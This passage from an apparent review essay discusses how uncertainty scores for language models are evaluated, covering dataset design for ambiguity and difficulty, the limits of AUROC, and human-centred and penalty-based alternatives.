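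These reports all concern models from 2025 or earlier, and providers can change what they return. Public weights offer more lasting access, although a model as large as DeepSeek's requires expensive hardware. Without returned probabilities or public weights, researchers have to rely on repeated sampling. Even returned probabilities may not capture a reasoning model's uncertainty if they cover only the final answer.

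### Proposals for better tests

Xia and colleagues argue that researchers need a dataset designed for uncertainty, because existing ones measure what models can do and mostly contain unambiguous questions. They propose that the dataset include different kinds of task, such as general questions, mathematics and translation, with questions ranging from simple to extremely hard. They also want its designers to be able to control how ambiguous each question is, so that they can test uncertainty scores against a known cause of uncertainty.

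The three-version questions by Goloburda and colleagues nearly satisfy the last rule, but they are all short and factual. A wide range of difficulty would help with the shortage of errors, if enough questions were near the limit of each model's ability. Researchers would also have to report results by difficulty and type of task. Otherwise a score could do well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones, as probably happened when Vashurin and colleagues pooled summaries with translations.

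*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic et al., 2025) argues, more fundamentally, that research on uncertainty should be more human-centred and should judge a score by whether it helps people make decisions. A better AUROC doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a doctor checks every answer with a stated confidence below 80% and accepts the rest. If a new method only improves the ranking of answers above 80%, AUROC rises but the doctor makes the same decisions. A score can also flag mainly the errors the doctor would have noticed anyway.

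One good reason to keep the standard metrics is that they need no participants, so researchers can compare dozens of methods on dozens of models and others can repeat the calculation. The results of a user study depend on who takes part, how the score is displayed and how serious a mistake would be, so they may not apply to another setting. The metrics can also rule out bad scores without a user study. If a confidence score has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check.

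A test with explicit penalties for wrong answers, such as the points system that Plaut and colleagues used, lies between the two. It measures the value of a system's decisions without involving people, but the result depends on the size of the penalty. It also assumes that the system acts on the score exactly as instructed, and only a study with real users can show whether people do the same.
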